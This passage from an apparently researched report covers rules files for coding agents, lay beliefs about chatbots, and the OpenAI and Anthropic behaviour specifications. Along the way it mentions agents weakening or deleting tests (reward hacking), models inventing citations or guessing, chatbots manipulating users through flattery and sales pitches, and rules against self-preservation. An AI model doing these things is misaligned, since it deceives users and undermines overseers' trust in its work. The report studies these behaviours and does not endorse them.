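Writing in capitals was therefore a reasonable response to models that gave instructions too little weight, but it can cause problems with models that take them literally. The evidence that models have changed in this way comes mainly from developers, who don't publish test results alongside their advice. Current models still don't follow every instruction. Even with the direct order, Opus 5 broke the rule about comments in about 22% of sessions. A user who suspects that a current model is ignoring an instruction may well be right.

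## Rules files written for coding agents

A rules file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is a text file in a software project that gives coding agents standing instructions. Agents normally load it at the start of every session, so each sentence in it affects all their later work on the project.

Rules files are unusually good evidence of what people believe about models. In open-source projects, anyone can read them, and the version history records when each line changed, often with a note on why. Developers revise them after an agent makes a mistake. A bad rule can lead to bad code in a project they maintain, whereas adding a threat to a chat message risks almost nothing.

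Habits from chat also appear in rules files. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a file that begins "You are an expert in TypeScript", and another project has a rule that the agent should not speculate without clear evidence.

### What popular projects write

On October 16, 2026, the code-sharing site GitHub listed 22,854 active projects with at least 1,000 stars in thirteen programming languages. For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked the main folder of each project for an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file. Of these projects, 26.3% had one or both files, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. In half of the projects with such files, the instructions were longer than about 800 words.

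Zarzycki used Anthropic's models to divide the files into 341,852 statements and label each one. His main estimates come from a weighted sample of 992 projects:

| Content of the rules files | Share of projects that have them |
|---|---|
| At least one rule | 98.2% |
| At least one rule marked as mandatory | 80.9% |
| At least one prohibition | 77.8% |
| A rule about verifying work before declaring it done | 49.7% |
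| A rule about writing tests | 48.2% |
| An incident or evidence cited for a rule | 10.8% |

Many of these rules can be read as a list of faults that developers expect. A developer who requires an agent to verify its work before calling it finished presumably expects that it might otherwise not do so. Some rules describe the fault precisely. Of the 2,586 files with rules about writing tests, 8.1% forbid trivial tests and 4.9% forbid skipping, weakening or deleting tests, a rule aimed at reward hacking.

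Other rules express no view of the agent's character. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 25,532 rules from 679 files, and 64.9% were specific to the project, such as where to find an access key, which even a capable and careful agent can't know in advance. Prohibitions can also express a policy. In Zarzycki's census, 7.4% of the files with rules about commit messages (the notes that accompany saved changes) forbid crediting the AI in those messages, and 3.5% require it. Some coding tools add this credit by default, so a project that forbids it may be objecting to a product's setting rather than to a mistake by the agent.

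Most projects give a reason for a rule somewhere in their files, but 74.0% of individual directives have none. Emphatic wording also doesn't reliably indicate past trouble. Zarzycki predicted that projects with more emphatic files would more often have rules about agents' typical failures, but they had them slightly less often.

One weakness of the census as evidence of belief is that the developers didn't write all of the text. In 33.1% of the projects, the instructions contain text from a generator or another tool, share a paragraph with other projects, or first appeared in a change credited to an AI. Counting only traces in the text itself, the share is 19.4%. In 11.5% of the projects, the file still has the opening line that Claude Code writes when a user asks it to create one. But somebody edited the instructions after they were created in 81.8% of the projects, so they had at least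 looked at the file again.

Text inserted by a tool can also express a well-founded belief. In 44 projects, a tool from the web framework Next.js had added a warning that the framework may differ from what the model learned in training. The developers of Next.js know they have changed it, so they have good reason to expect a model's knowledge of it to be out of date.

Second, the topic labels are uncertain. Zarzycki labeled 60 statements himself before looking at the models' labels. He agreed with the models on whether a statement was a description or a rule in 82–83% of cases, excluding those labeled as references, but he agreed on the broad subject in only 43–50%. The models agreed with each other much more often, so they applied the categories consistently, but a person might apply them differently. The estimate that about half of the projects require verification is therefore rough.

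### What developers change, and why

Cai and colleagues studied how rules change over time. They collected 7,310 rules from 83 projects whose developers said they had used AI code editors such as Cursor and Windsurf, traced 1,540 changes to the rules, and surveyed 99 practitioners. Most of the projects were small, and half had a single contributor.

In the survey, 78% said that correcting AI errors prompts them to modify their rules. But of the 504 changes in the project histories that had a clear reason, only 32, or 6%, were corrections. More than half extended the rules to new parts of the project or added background information.

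Cai and colleagues suggest that developers remember frustrating errors better than routine updates. This may be true, but the two figures also measure different things. Survey respondents reported what prompts them to change their rules, so someone who had made one correction and twenty routine updates could truthfully select "correction". The 6% may also be too low, because the researchers excluded changes with no clear reason, about two thirds of the total. If a developer fixed an agent's mistake but described the change as "update rules", that correction would probably not be counted.

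Of the 32 corrections, 22 added a rule, seven modified one and three deleted one. Cai and colleagues conclude that developers usually respond to an error by adding a prohibition. But they don't report how many of the 22 additions were prohibitions, and they had used new prohibitions as one of the signs that a change was a correction. The data show that developers add rules more often than they rewrite them, but can't show how often corrections are prohibitions.

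The rules people write most often also differ from the ones they call important. Practitioners gave rules about system architecture the highest average importance rating, 4.25 out of 5, but these made up only 2.7% of the rules in the projects. Rules about workflow, such as running the tests before saving a change, were the largest group at 9.3%, but their rating was among the lowest.

This gap is less contradictory than it seems, because people considered nearly all 25 categories fairly important, with average ratings ranging only from 3.61 to 4.25. A workflow may also take a dozen sentences to describe, while an architecture can take just one. Cai and colleagues also attribute the gap to small errors in formatting and procedure, which are frequent, visible and easy to write a rule against. Nearly half of the practitioners said they add rules only when the AI makes mistakes. If this explanation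 is right, rules files overrepresent faults that are easy to describe. A developer who finds an agent's designs clumsy, for example, may not know what rule to write.

The survey also adds to the doubt about who writes these files. When asked how they create rules, 72% of the practitioners said they have an AI generate them and then refine the result. Many of these files probably show no sign of AI generation, in which case Zarzycki's figure of one third is too low.

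### A placebo for rules files

Suppose a developer who believes that an agent neglects unusual inputs writes "handle edge cases" in the rules file, and the agent starts to solve more tasks. The improvement wouldn't prove that she was right about the agent, because any file of sensible-looking instructions might have had the same effect. To find out, she would need to compare her file with an equally sensible-looking one that is unrelated to her theory, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo.

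Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which the agent's repair must pass the project's tests. They first ran every task three times without rules and kept 58 that the agent had solved once or twice, because tasks that it always or never solves can't show whether a rule helps.

They then ran the 58 tasks without rules and with seven different rules files:

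| Rules file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Best practices chosen by the researchers | 63.8% |
| Three community files drawn at random | 63.8% |
| Popular community files | 60.3% |
| Files for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Files for the right kind of programming | 56.9% |
| The popular files with their sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Community files originally written as CLAUDE.md | 56.9% |

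The random files raised the agent's score by 13.8 percentage points over having no file, the same gain as the carefully chosen rules. Rules for the wrong kind of programming, such as advice on web interfaces for a Python task, did slightly better than rules for the right kind. If the chosen rules worked by correcting particular faults in the agent, files that don't address those faults should have helped less. The researchers suggest that any structured set of instructions puts the agent into a more careful mode. They haven't yet tested whether a single line such as "follow best practices" would do the same.

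The experiment separates the claim that the file helps from the claim that the developer's theory of the agent is right, which developers tend to conflate. It only weakly supports the claim that the file helps. A gain of 13.8 points is eight tasks out of 58. If the file made no difference on the other 442 tasks in the full set, the overall score would rise by 1.6 points. None of the seven files did significantly better than no file. Zhang and colleagues instead point out that all seven did better, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

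But the seven results aren't independent, because they all share one baseline, as in the Wharton tests of threats. In a second experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent solved an average of 60.3% without rules over three runs. Compared with that average, two of the seven files did better, one did the same and four did worse. The apparent benefit of having a file could therefore be mostly due to an unlucky first run without rules.

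The evidence that a rules file's content doesn't matter is also limited. With 58 tasks, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, so a good file might still be somewhat better than a random one. But a developer who sees a gain after adding a rule can't assume it confirms her theory, since irrelevant rules or chance can produce a gain of this size.

### Prohibitions and instructions

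The title *Guardrails Beat Guidance* comes from a further experiment on individual rules. The researchers started with 18 rules and 35 tasks, removed one rule at a time, and counted how many tasks the agent solved. Removing any of three rules, all prohibitions, lowered the score by more than five points. Removing any of four others, all of which told the agent to do something, raised it by more than five points. "Handle edge cases" was one of these four, so the developer in the example above might have made her agent worse.

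The most useful rule prohibited reorganizing code unrelated to the task. Without it, the agent solved seven fewer tasks. This was the only statistically significant result for a single rule, and it wouldn't remain significant after correcting for the 18 rules tested. The other two prohibitions made a difference of three and two tasks.

Other results from the same paper complicate the pattern. Two of the five prohibitions on the list made little difference. The researchers also tested each rule alone on 17 tasks that the agent usually solved without help. In that test, "Do not install new dependencies", one of the three helpful prohibitions, was among the three rules with the worst results. The agent failed four of the 17 tasks with it, when about two failures would be expected by chance. When the researchers compared sets of ten rules of the same type, the agent solved 60.3% of the tasks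 with the set of prohibitions and 63.8% with the set about tools and procedures.

It is plausible that the agent tends to do too much and that a rule against unrelated changes restrains it. The tasks also favor that rule, because a small repair that passes the tests counts as a complete success. The same rule would hinder a project whose owner wants the surrounding code cleaned up. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and ask for tests with other agents and tasks.

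### Following a rule without solving more tasks

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that rules failed mostly because following them didn't help, rather than because agents ignored them. They tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from less familiar projects whose developers had written rules files.

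Files the agents generated for themselves lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second. Developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, though developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. Generated files raised costs by 20–23%, and developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

The agents clearly read the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a program for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and looked through more of the code, which partly explains the higher costs. Many files include an overview of the project, as some agent developers recommend, but these overviews didn't help the agents find the relevant files sooner. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, spent extra steps searching for the rules file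 and rereading it, even though the file's text was already in the prompt.

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated rules files for now and writing only what the agent can't learn from the rest of the project. But their measure of success is narrow, because it counts a task as solved if the code passes the tests, whether or not it follows the project's style. A team that wants every contributor to use uv succeeds when the agent uses it, even if the agent solves no more tasks.

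Evidence on efficiency is also mixed. An earlier study of Codex agents, cited in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), found that rules files saved time and tokens (the units of text that models process and customers pay for).

Cai and colleagues describe experiments by Damon McMillan in which the length and structure of a rules file, and the position of an instruction within it, had a negligible effect on whether agents followed the instruction. The kind of task mattered more, and agents became less likely to comply as they wrote more code in a session. Moving an ignored rule to the top of the file will therefore probably not get agents to follow it.

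### When the code and the rule disagree

Agents also learn from the code they find in a project. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when this code conflicts with a written rule. In one task, an agent had to add a feature that returns a record with an identification number. The feature could return the number as a numeral, 1, or as text, "1". Both versions passed the tests, so the researchers could see which one the agent chose when neither was wrong.

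Across six such choices, four agents nearly always preferred the same option when the project had no relevant code to copy. When all the existing code did the opposite, they copied it in 359 of 360 trials. The researchers then added guidance that contradicted the existing code:

| Guidance | Trials in which the agent followed it and the code worked |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| An example of the desired code | 38 of 60 |
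| A written rule with priority over existing code | 59 of 60 |
| The rule and the example | 60 of 60 |

In a separate test, a rule placed in the rules file worked in all 60 trials. In four real open-source projects, it raised the number of successful trials from 0 to 117 out of 120.

These rules were easy to follow because each clearly specified one choice in one new piece of code. Even Claude Opus 5 was much less reliable in the earlier test by Tsuchida and colleagues, which required agents to put a comment in every function they added or changed. Following a rule throughout a session is harder than applying it once, which fits the decline McMillan observed.

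Zhu and colleagues also found that agents copied the files closest to their task and almost never copied a conflicting pattern from a similar part of the project (13 of 1,079 trials). Oversight doesn't explain this, because in one group of 45 trials the other files appeared in the agent's context every time, and the agent explicitly discussed the conflict in 22 of them. A developer who sees an agent depart from the convention used in most of the project may think it careless, when it has carefully followed a nearby file. Writing down which convention to follow would correct the behavior even if the developer never learned the cause.

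Some developers test whether the agent still has their instructions. One respondent to the survey by Cai and colleagues used rules that had the agent address the user by special titles. If the agent stops using the title, the instructions have probably dropped out of its context. Someone who saw such a rule in a public file might think it was a whim, or that the developer wanted deference from a machine.

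### Deleting instructions

Companies that make coding agents have begun to remove instructions they once considered necessary. In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 and had measured no loss on its coding evaluations.

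One of the deleted passages told Claude to write no comments by default and never to write long ones. Anthropic says it accepted a rule that was wrong for some users because older models' comments were often incorrect. The new prompt tells Claude to "Write code that reads like the surrounding code". How much Claude comments should now depend on the existing code, which the agents in experiments by Zhu and colleagues already tended to copy.

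Anthropic also found that instructions from different sources conflicted. A single request could include both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually inferred what the user wanted, but this took more reasoning. The company now advises customers to keep CLAUDE.md short and use most of it to describe unexpected features of their code.

The 80% figure overstates how much guidance Anthropic abandoned, because it moved the instructions on verification and code review into separate files that Claude can load when needed. The lack of a measured loss shows only that the newer models didn't need the deleted text for those evaluations. The rules may well have helped older models, as Anthropic believes.

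OpenAI also found that shorter system prompts raised scores on its internal coding tests by 10–15% and reduced token use by 41–66%, according to *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026), a blog post about using OpenAI's Codex agent. OpenAI reported these results in a guide published with GPT-5.6 on July 9. It had already explained in its GPT-5.5 guide that old prompts often spell out too many steps, since earlier models were more likely to drift from the task without them. For the newer model, the extra detail could add noise or make answers mechanical.

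According to the blog post, an AGENTS.md in the older style is "actively degrading" readers' results. The figures don't establish that, since they come from OpenAI's own system prompts and not from customers' rules files, which often contain facts the model has no other way to get. In the second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the agent's success rate stayed between 59% and 67% with anywhere from 0 to 50 rules in the file, so length alone doesn't seem to be the problem, at least for that model. Instructions that contradict each other or prescribe unnecessary steps are more likely causes.

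OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2 shows how quickly a sensible rule can become outdated. It suggests reconsidering instructions such as "be concise", because the new models write more concisely by default. It also offers prompts for behaviors OpenAI has noticed in these models, including a tendency to propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. A customer who adopts one of those prompts today may need to delete it after the next release.

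Most projects are less able than these companies to decide which rules to delete. Anthropic can remove a paragraph and rerun its evaluations, but a volunteer who maintains a small library has no such tests. Developers also tend to add rules more often than they remove them, so a file can come to reflect beliefs about several generations of models. Most rules come without a reason, so the next maintainer who reads "do not weaken the tests" often can't tell whether someone wrote it because of what an agent did last week or what a retired model did in 2025, or copied it from another project's file.

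## What users say when researchers ask them

A developer who adds "do not make up citations" to a rules file seldom records what they think the model was doing when it made one up. If a researcher asked, the developer could express three kinds of belief. The first is about what the model can do, such as search a library catalog. The second is about how it behaves, such as that it tends to fill a gap with something plausible. The third is about why it behaves that way, such as that it wants to look clever, that its makers trained it to please, or that it only predicts text. A person can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. The rule depends mostly on the belief about behavior, but researchers have learned more about what users think models can do, and have asked more often whether people think models have minds.

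### Ten people and a chef

In an early study, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched ten people who weren't AI experts write prompts in a tool for designing chatbots without code. The participants thought aloud as they tried to turn a plain recipe bot into a professional chef who would guide an amateur through cooking a dish, with jokes, analogies and some small talk.

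According to *How laypeople try (and fail) to design LLM prompts*, a study summary on the software blog Chuniversiteit, participants mostly instructed the bot as they would a person. If the bot was humorless, they added a line such as "Make some jokes". They preferred this to giving it examples of good conversations, although examples often work better. Two seemed to think the bot would remember earlier conversations with users, and the non-programmers in particular found it odd that it started afresh each time.

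They also drew conclusions from very few attempts. Most declared a prompt successful after one good reply, and gave up on a prompt if the first or second reply was bad. They rarely reworded an instruction that had failed and were quick to decide that the bot couldn't do what they wanted, mistaking a problem of wording for a lack of ability. They would probably have decided the same about Google's Gemma model, which mostly ignored one rule against guessing until researchers reworded it. None of the ten used the tool's feature for testing prompts systematically. People who work this way will end up with a collection of rules that each worked once.

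A study of ten people on one cooking task can show that these mistakes happen, but not how common they are. Models also followed plain instructions less well at the time, so talking to a model as one would to a person is much better advice now than it was in 2023.

### Requests for things the model couldn't do

People may behave differently when a researcher is listening. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by reading chat logs. The logs came from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations between anonymous users and a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The chatbot could only read and write text. It couldn't open web pages, run programs or recall earlier conversations, so a request for any of these suggests that the user overestimated what it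 could do.

The researchers drew 500 conversations at random from those in English that contained Python code. In 50 of them, at least two researchers agreed that they saw a possible misconception. These were the most common, with some conversations counted more than once:

| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Opening a web page or knowing its contents | 20 |
| Finding errors that appear only when a program runs | 14 |
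| Working out an algebraic expression | 7 |
| Running a program | 4 |
| Remembering an earlier conversation | 4 |

Some cases are fairly clear. One user named a data file, linked to a GitHub page and asked for a line plot of one column. Another received a program and replied, "make the code run and check for input 5".

In other cases, it is hard to infer a user's belief from their request. One user asked for code that wouldn't give them an error. Nobody can guarantee that without running the program, so the user may have thought the chatbot could run it. Or they may have known it couldn't, and worded the request strongly in the hope of getting more careful code. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such a prompt may reflect a strategy rather than a belief. They also noticed that users often pasted in error messages, which suggests that those users didn't expect the chatbot to reproduce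 the errors.

The researchers' own disagreements reflect this difficulty. Three team members who hadn't chosen the 50 conversations labeled 29 of them. Their agreement with the existing labels was between 0.43 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the paper treats 0.67 as the minimum for moderate agreement. The measure was also lenient, because it counted two sets of labels as agreeing if they shared a label. The counts are therefore rough, though the examples with web links are convincing.

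Logs also omit the requests people never make because they think a model can't fulfill them, and better labeling wouldn't fix this. A study of requests can therefore identify people who overestimate a model but will almost always miss those who underestimate it, such as the participants who gave up on the chef after two attempts.

Many of these mistakes were also about a particular product rather than AI in general. In 2023, OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to run Python code, at first as an option for paying customers. Someone who had used this feature in OpenAI's product might then have asked WildChat's chatbot to run a program, wrongly assuming that a similar-looking product could do the same. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that chatbots should display which common features they lack, since users tend to assume they have more than they do.

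Researchers learn more from what users say when they can check it against logs. In one earlier study that O'Brien and colleagues describe, programmers said that ChatGPT was searching Google for them, but the logs confirmed that web search was off. In another, students most commonly pictured ChatGPT-like assistants as systems that retrieve stored information, often by keyword. Some were alarmed when the same prompt produced a different program the second time.

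A user who believes the model looks facts up would mean "do not make up citations" as an order to stick to the records, and would see an invented citation as disobedience. But a model that produces citations from what it absorbed in training may have no record to stick to.

### Explanations given in interviews

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) describes folk theories that laypeople expressed in focus groups about where chatbots get their knowledge, what characteristics they have and what users can expect of them. People built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying chatbots out and comparing them with familiar objects. The terms can mislead, since a person who hears that a system "learns" could easily conclude that it learns from their corrections, as a pupil would.

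Li and colleagues also conclude that folk theories shape the strategies people use with chatbots. If so, habits are some evidence of beliefs. But the conclusion rests on what people said in discussions, and people may not use the strategies they describe to a group. Participants can also adopt one person's good analogy as their own theory for the rest of the session.

Some people attribute mental states even to a model that doesn't talk. *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?* (Di Lodovico, 2025) reports interviews in which 20 people explained why Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, had produced the images it did. Their theories varied widely, and some attributed "mental states" to the model. Chatbots give people an obvious reason to treat them as having minds by saying "I think" and "I'm sorry", but an image generator gives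 no such cue.

Still, the interviewers were asking for explanations, and people can usually give one whether or not they had it before. For example, someone who asks for a picture of a pianist and gets one with six fingers on each hand may, when asked why, say the model "thought" more fingers would suit a pianist. That could be a real theory or a figure of speech, as when a driver says the car doesn't want to start. The interviewer could find out by asking what the model would do next, since only a real theory leads to a prediction.

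Experience seems to affect how people explain a chatbot's behavior. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study of undergraduates, summarizes work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how users react when a chatbot writes nonsense. People who had a background in computer science or used language models heavily treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, which they found uncanny and frightening.

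### Whose fault is a flattering chatbot?

The most detailed evidence about motives comes from interviews on manipulation. For *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), Shi, Xiao and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29, nearly all of whom used language models at least several times a week. In each of eleven scenarios, every participant compared two replies to the same request, one of them manipulative. In one scenario the chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counselor, and in another it answered a question about bedroom lighting with a list of products to buy. The recruitment notice did not mention manipulation.

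Of the 34 participants, 31 noticed a sales pitch, but only 17 noticed excessive flattery and 19 noticed an answer padded to keep the user reading. Many thought compliments and long explanations were ordinary chatbot behavior.

The interviewers asked who was responsible, and the answers depended on the scenario. In the fake counselor scenario, 22 people named the company, eight the model and two the user. For a reply with invented academic references, 13 named the model, 11 the company and two the user. Six people blamed the user for being taken in by flattery.

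Users can blame the model without believing that it has motives. One participant who blamed it said that "the model itself might have bias", and another spoke of "the LLM's nature to respond to input". Both remarks describe something closer to a disposition than a plan. Blaming the company is ambiguous too. One participant accused the company of making the model do this intentionally, but people can also hold a company responsible for a fault that nobody intended, such as a car's bad brakes.

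Other participants did talk about motives, and Shi and colleagues describe three ways they explained the replies. Some thought the system was using flattery or a tone of authority to persuade them. Others insisted that the model was only predicting text. A middle group acknowledged that it had no inner states but still described its replies in terms that implied care, desire or disappointment. The researchers give no numbers for these groups, so the study shows that all three views exist among young, frequent users but not which is most common.

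The interviews may have produced some of these views. The interviewers asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, and explained the supposed manipulation to participants who said no. They then asked who was to blame, giving the model, the company and the user as examples. Any participant who had never wondered whether a chatbot has a reason to flatter them had to form an opinion within the hour.

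### Surveys of minds and feelings

Surveys reach more people, but respondents can only rate what the researchers thought to list. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 survey in which 470 US adults without specialized knowledge of AI rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7. Cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, averaged 4.60. Capacities the researchers labeled emotional, which also included having intentions, beliefs and free will, averaged 1.75. If most people share these views, few should expect a model to want a $200 tip.

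Before the survey, three quarters of the participants had watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video raised the average rating for emotional capacities to 2.15, compared with 1.62 among everyone else, and the average for cognitive capacities to 5.00, compared with 4.47. The machine and tool videos didn't change these ratings, but people who had watched any video were more confident in their ratings. Chen and colleagues found the same effect of the companion video in August 2025 with 604 new participants. People's answers about a model's mind therefore depend partly on what they have just heard, although the emotional ratings were near the bottom of the scale even after the companion video.

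Wording alone seems to matter less. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 815 US participants read several pages about AI. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and others read about the "mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to their views on questions such as who is to blame when AI causes harm, or whether people will lose control of it. Articles about the dangers of AI did change people's views. This is consistent with the effect of the companion video, which made a claim about what language models are instead of describing the same facts in different words. The researchers who showed the video also asked different questions, about minds.

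A 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming found what looks like much less skepticism. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a majority of the study's representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. But if "some degree" includes every answer above the lowest, most people could have given such an answer while the average stayed under 2 out of 7. Both results would then fit a public that mostly thinks chatbots have little or no inner life but hesitates to say they have none.

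Colombatto and Fleming also found that more frequent users attributed more experience to ChatGPT. The same pattern appears in a survey from May 2026 by Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes, a group that made up 27% of the adults they screened. The table gives the share who agreed, strongly or somewhat, with each statement about AI:

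| Statement | All | Low AI usage | High AI usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from its encounters with me | 75% | 57% | 87% |
| Has the capacity to think and reason | 60% | 33% | 76% |
| Understands me as a person | 43% | 14% | 61% |
| Makes moral judgments about right and wrong | 42% | 18% | 58% |
| Cares about my well-being | 36% | 12% | 53% |

More than half of the heaviest users in this group think that AI cares about them. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) quotes one respondent who wrote, "I trust AI because he’s completely aware of who I am". McStay and Bakir's *Do AI Companions Understand?* (2026) surveyed 1,009 AI companion users in Britain aged 13 to 18, and most said that the companions understand.

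These figures shouldn't be applied to everyone who writes prompts. People who turn to AI for comfort are more likely than others to think that it cares, and those who think so have a reason to use it more. Heavy use may therefore result from the belief as much as cause it. Rapp and colleagues may have found that heavy users treat nonsense as a plain error because their heavy users were mostly people who write code or study. Most Britons in the Ipsos poll on politeness, which wasn't limited to companion users, disagreed that AI can feel emotion.

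The statements are also ambiguous. Someone who agrees that AI learns from them may mean that their chatbot saves notes about them, which some products do, or that the underlying model changes as they talk, which it normally doesn't. "Cares about my well-being" could mean that the chatbot feels concern for the user or only that it often asks how they slept.

Surveys of the general population have asked simpler questions. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 29% of 5,119 US adults named chatbots as the first technology that AI brings to mind, and 8% named robots or science fiction. About half didn't use chatbots. None of these figures measures whether people think a model has a motive to deceive them. A person could rate a chatbot 1 out of 7 for "having intentions" and still suspect that it flatters them to keep them talking, because they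 think the company wants it to.

### The belief behind the rule

Most prompting habits rest on a belief about how a model tends to behave, such as that it guesses, leaves work unfinished or ignores instructions. These studies barely cover such beliefs. Researchers didn't ask participants to estimate how often a chatbot invents an answer when it doesn't know one, or whether telling it not to would help. The survey on rules files came closer with a question about what leads practitioners to change a rule, but it covered only developers.

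Users mention beliefs about a model's tendencies in passing. One of Shi and colleagues' participants recognized the invented references at once because ChatGPT had often given her links that didn't match their contents. Another said that the model tends to "tell you whatever you want to hear", but didn't mind. Such impressions may fade when a product is useful. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* that people become more cautious after encountering deceptive information from a model but come to trust the technology more once they see advantages in using it.

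Shi and colleagues also asked what users could do about manipulation, and some of the answers were prompts. One woman said she would tell the chatbot that she had "no interest in buying anything right now". Others would ask for just the facts, without promotion or flattery. A man who had seen a politically slanted answer said "You can't change the model", so he thought all he could do was stop using it. These participants disagreed about whether an instruction can change a model's tendencies, and every anti-guessing rule depends on the belief that it can. Nobody checked whether the woman writes such lines in her own chats, or how well she expected the line to work.

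None of these studies asked the same people what they habitually write, why they write it and what they predict it will do. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues came closest, since they saw the prompts and heard some of the reasoning behind them. The interviews on manipulation collected participants' reasons and the instructions they proposed, but for imaginary situations. The Ipsos poll covered a habit and a prediction by asking about politeness and its expected benefit. WildChat contains a huge number of real requests but doesn't record why users wrote them.

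A chatbot could collect all three by occasionally asking a question before it replies. For example, the user who wanted code that wouldn't give an error may have expected the chatbot to run the program first, in which case they were wrong about what it could do. Or they may only have hoped that the demand would make it more careful. That is a theory about how the chatbot behaves, and the next few programs would have given the user some evidence on whether it was right.

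## What developers intend and how users learn of it

A user who suspects a chatbot of guessing or cutting corners can check whether its maker wants it to. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in 2024. Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Many prompting habits ask for things that these documents already require. But both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described, so a user who correctly suspects a model of cutting corners may still be wrong to think its maker wants that.

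OpenAI's Model Spec is mainly for people, who can use it to tell whether a behavior "is a bug or a feature", according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is written primarily for Claude itself and plays a crucial role in its training.

The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives each rule a level of authority. No message in a conversation can override a root rule. An explicit instruction overrides a user-level default, and a hint is enough to override a guideline, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

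### No answer is better than a wrong one

OpenAI ranks five outcomes for questions a model may get wrong, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. One example involves MD5 hashes, codes that a program can calculate exactly from any text. The model should give the hash of "hello", which appears all over the web, but for "gremlin" it should express uncertainty and recommend a program that calculates hashes. Anthropic has a similar aim. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists "Calibrated" among the constitution's honesty properties, which means that Claude's confidence should match how often it is right.

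A user who writes "if you don't know, say so" is asking for what both companies already want. The instruction makes sense only if the model might guess unless told not to, and there is good reason to think it might, since GPT-6.2 Astra often guessed even when Artificial Analysis told it not to.

OpenAI's ranking orders the outcomes from best to worst but doesn't specify how much worse one is than the next. Like "do not guess", it leaves the confidence threshold up to the model, so two models could both comply and guess at very different rates.

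Expressing uncertainty is also only a guideline, so a user may turn it off by accident. For example, a prompt that asks for a date and nothing else, like Kalai's birthday prompt, rules out "I think". By default, the model should avoid stating its confidence as a percentage, so a user who wants a number has to ask for it.

### Threats, tips and insults

A threat of shutdown can motivate a model only if it wants to keep running, and the offer of a tip only if it wants money. OpenAI's models must not pursue self-preservation or accumulate resources for their own sake, under a root rule called "No other objectives". Another root rule is that moral pressure, such as a claim that thousands of people will die unless the model complies, must not change how the model interprets higher-authority rules.

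These rules limit the goals a model may have and what pressure can make it do. The passage against sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, applies to the quality of answers. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A chemistry question should therefore get the same factual answer whether the user adds "Please" or "Hey gofer." In Dobariya and Kumar's larger test, ChatGPT-4o came close to this standard, but GPT-5-nano did not.

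The Spec allows the model to match the user's style. The default tone is professional, but a greeting of "yooooooooo" should get a casual reply. The model can even play along with mild pressure. In one example, a user insists that it pick a side in a debate because "otherwise I will get punished", and it flips an imaginary coin. The Spec therefore supports users' expectation that politeness will affect the tone of a reply, but not that it will make the reply more accurate.

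Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reports that since November 12, 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The policy still allows ordinary frustration, dark fiction and testing. Anthropic enforces the ban through a feature, introduced in August 2025 as a last resort, that lets Claude end a conversation.

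Anthropic described the feature tentatively, as exploratory work on "potential model welfare", though a reader could take the ban as a sign that the company thinks insults hurt Claude. OpenAI says its models should neither claim nor deny that they are conscious, and should not pretend to have feelings. None of this gives users a reason to think that an insult will improve an answer.

### Long lists and thinking time

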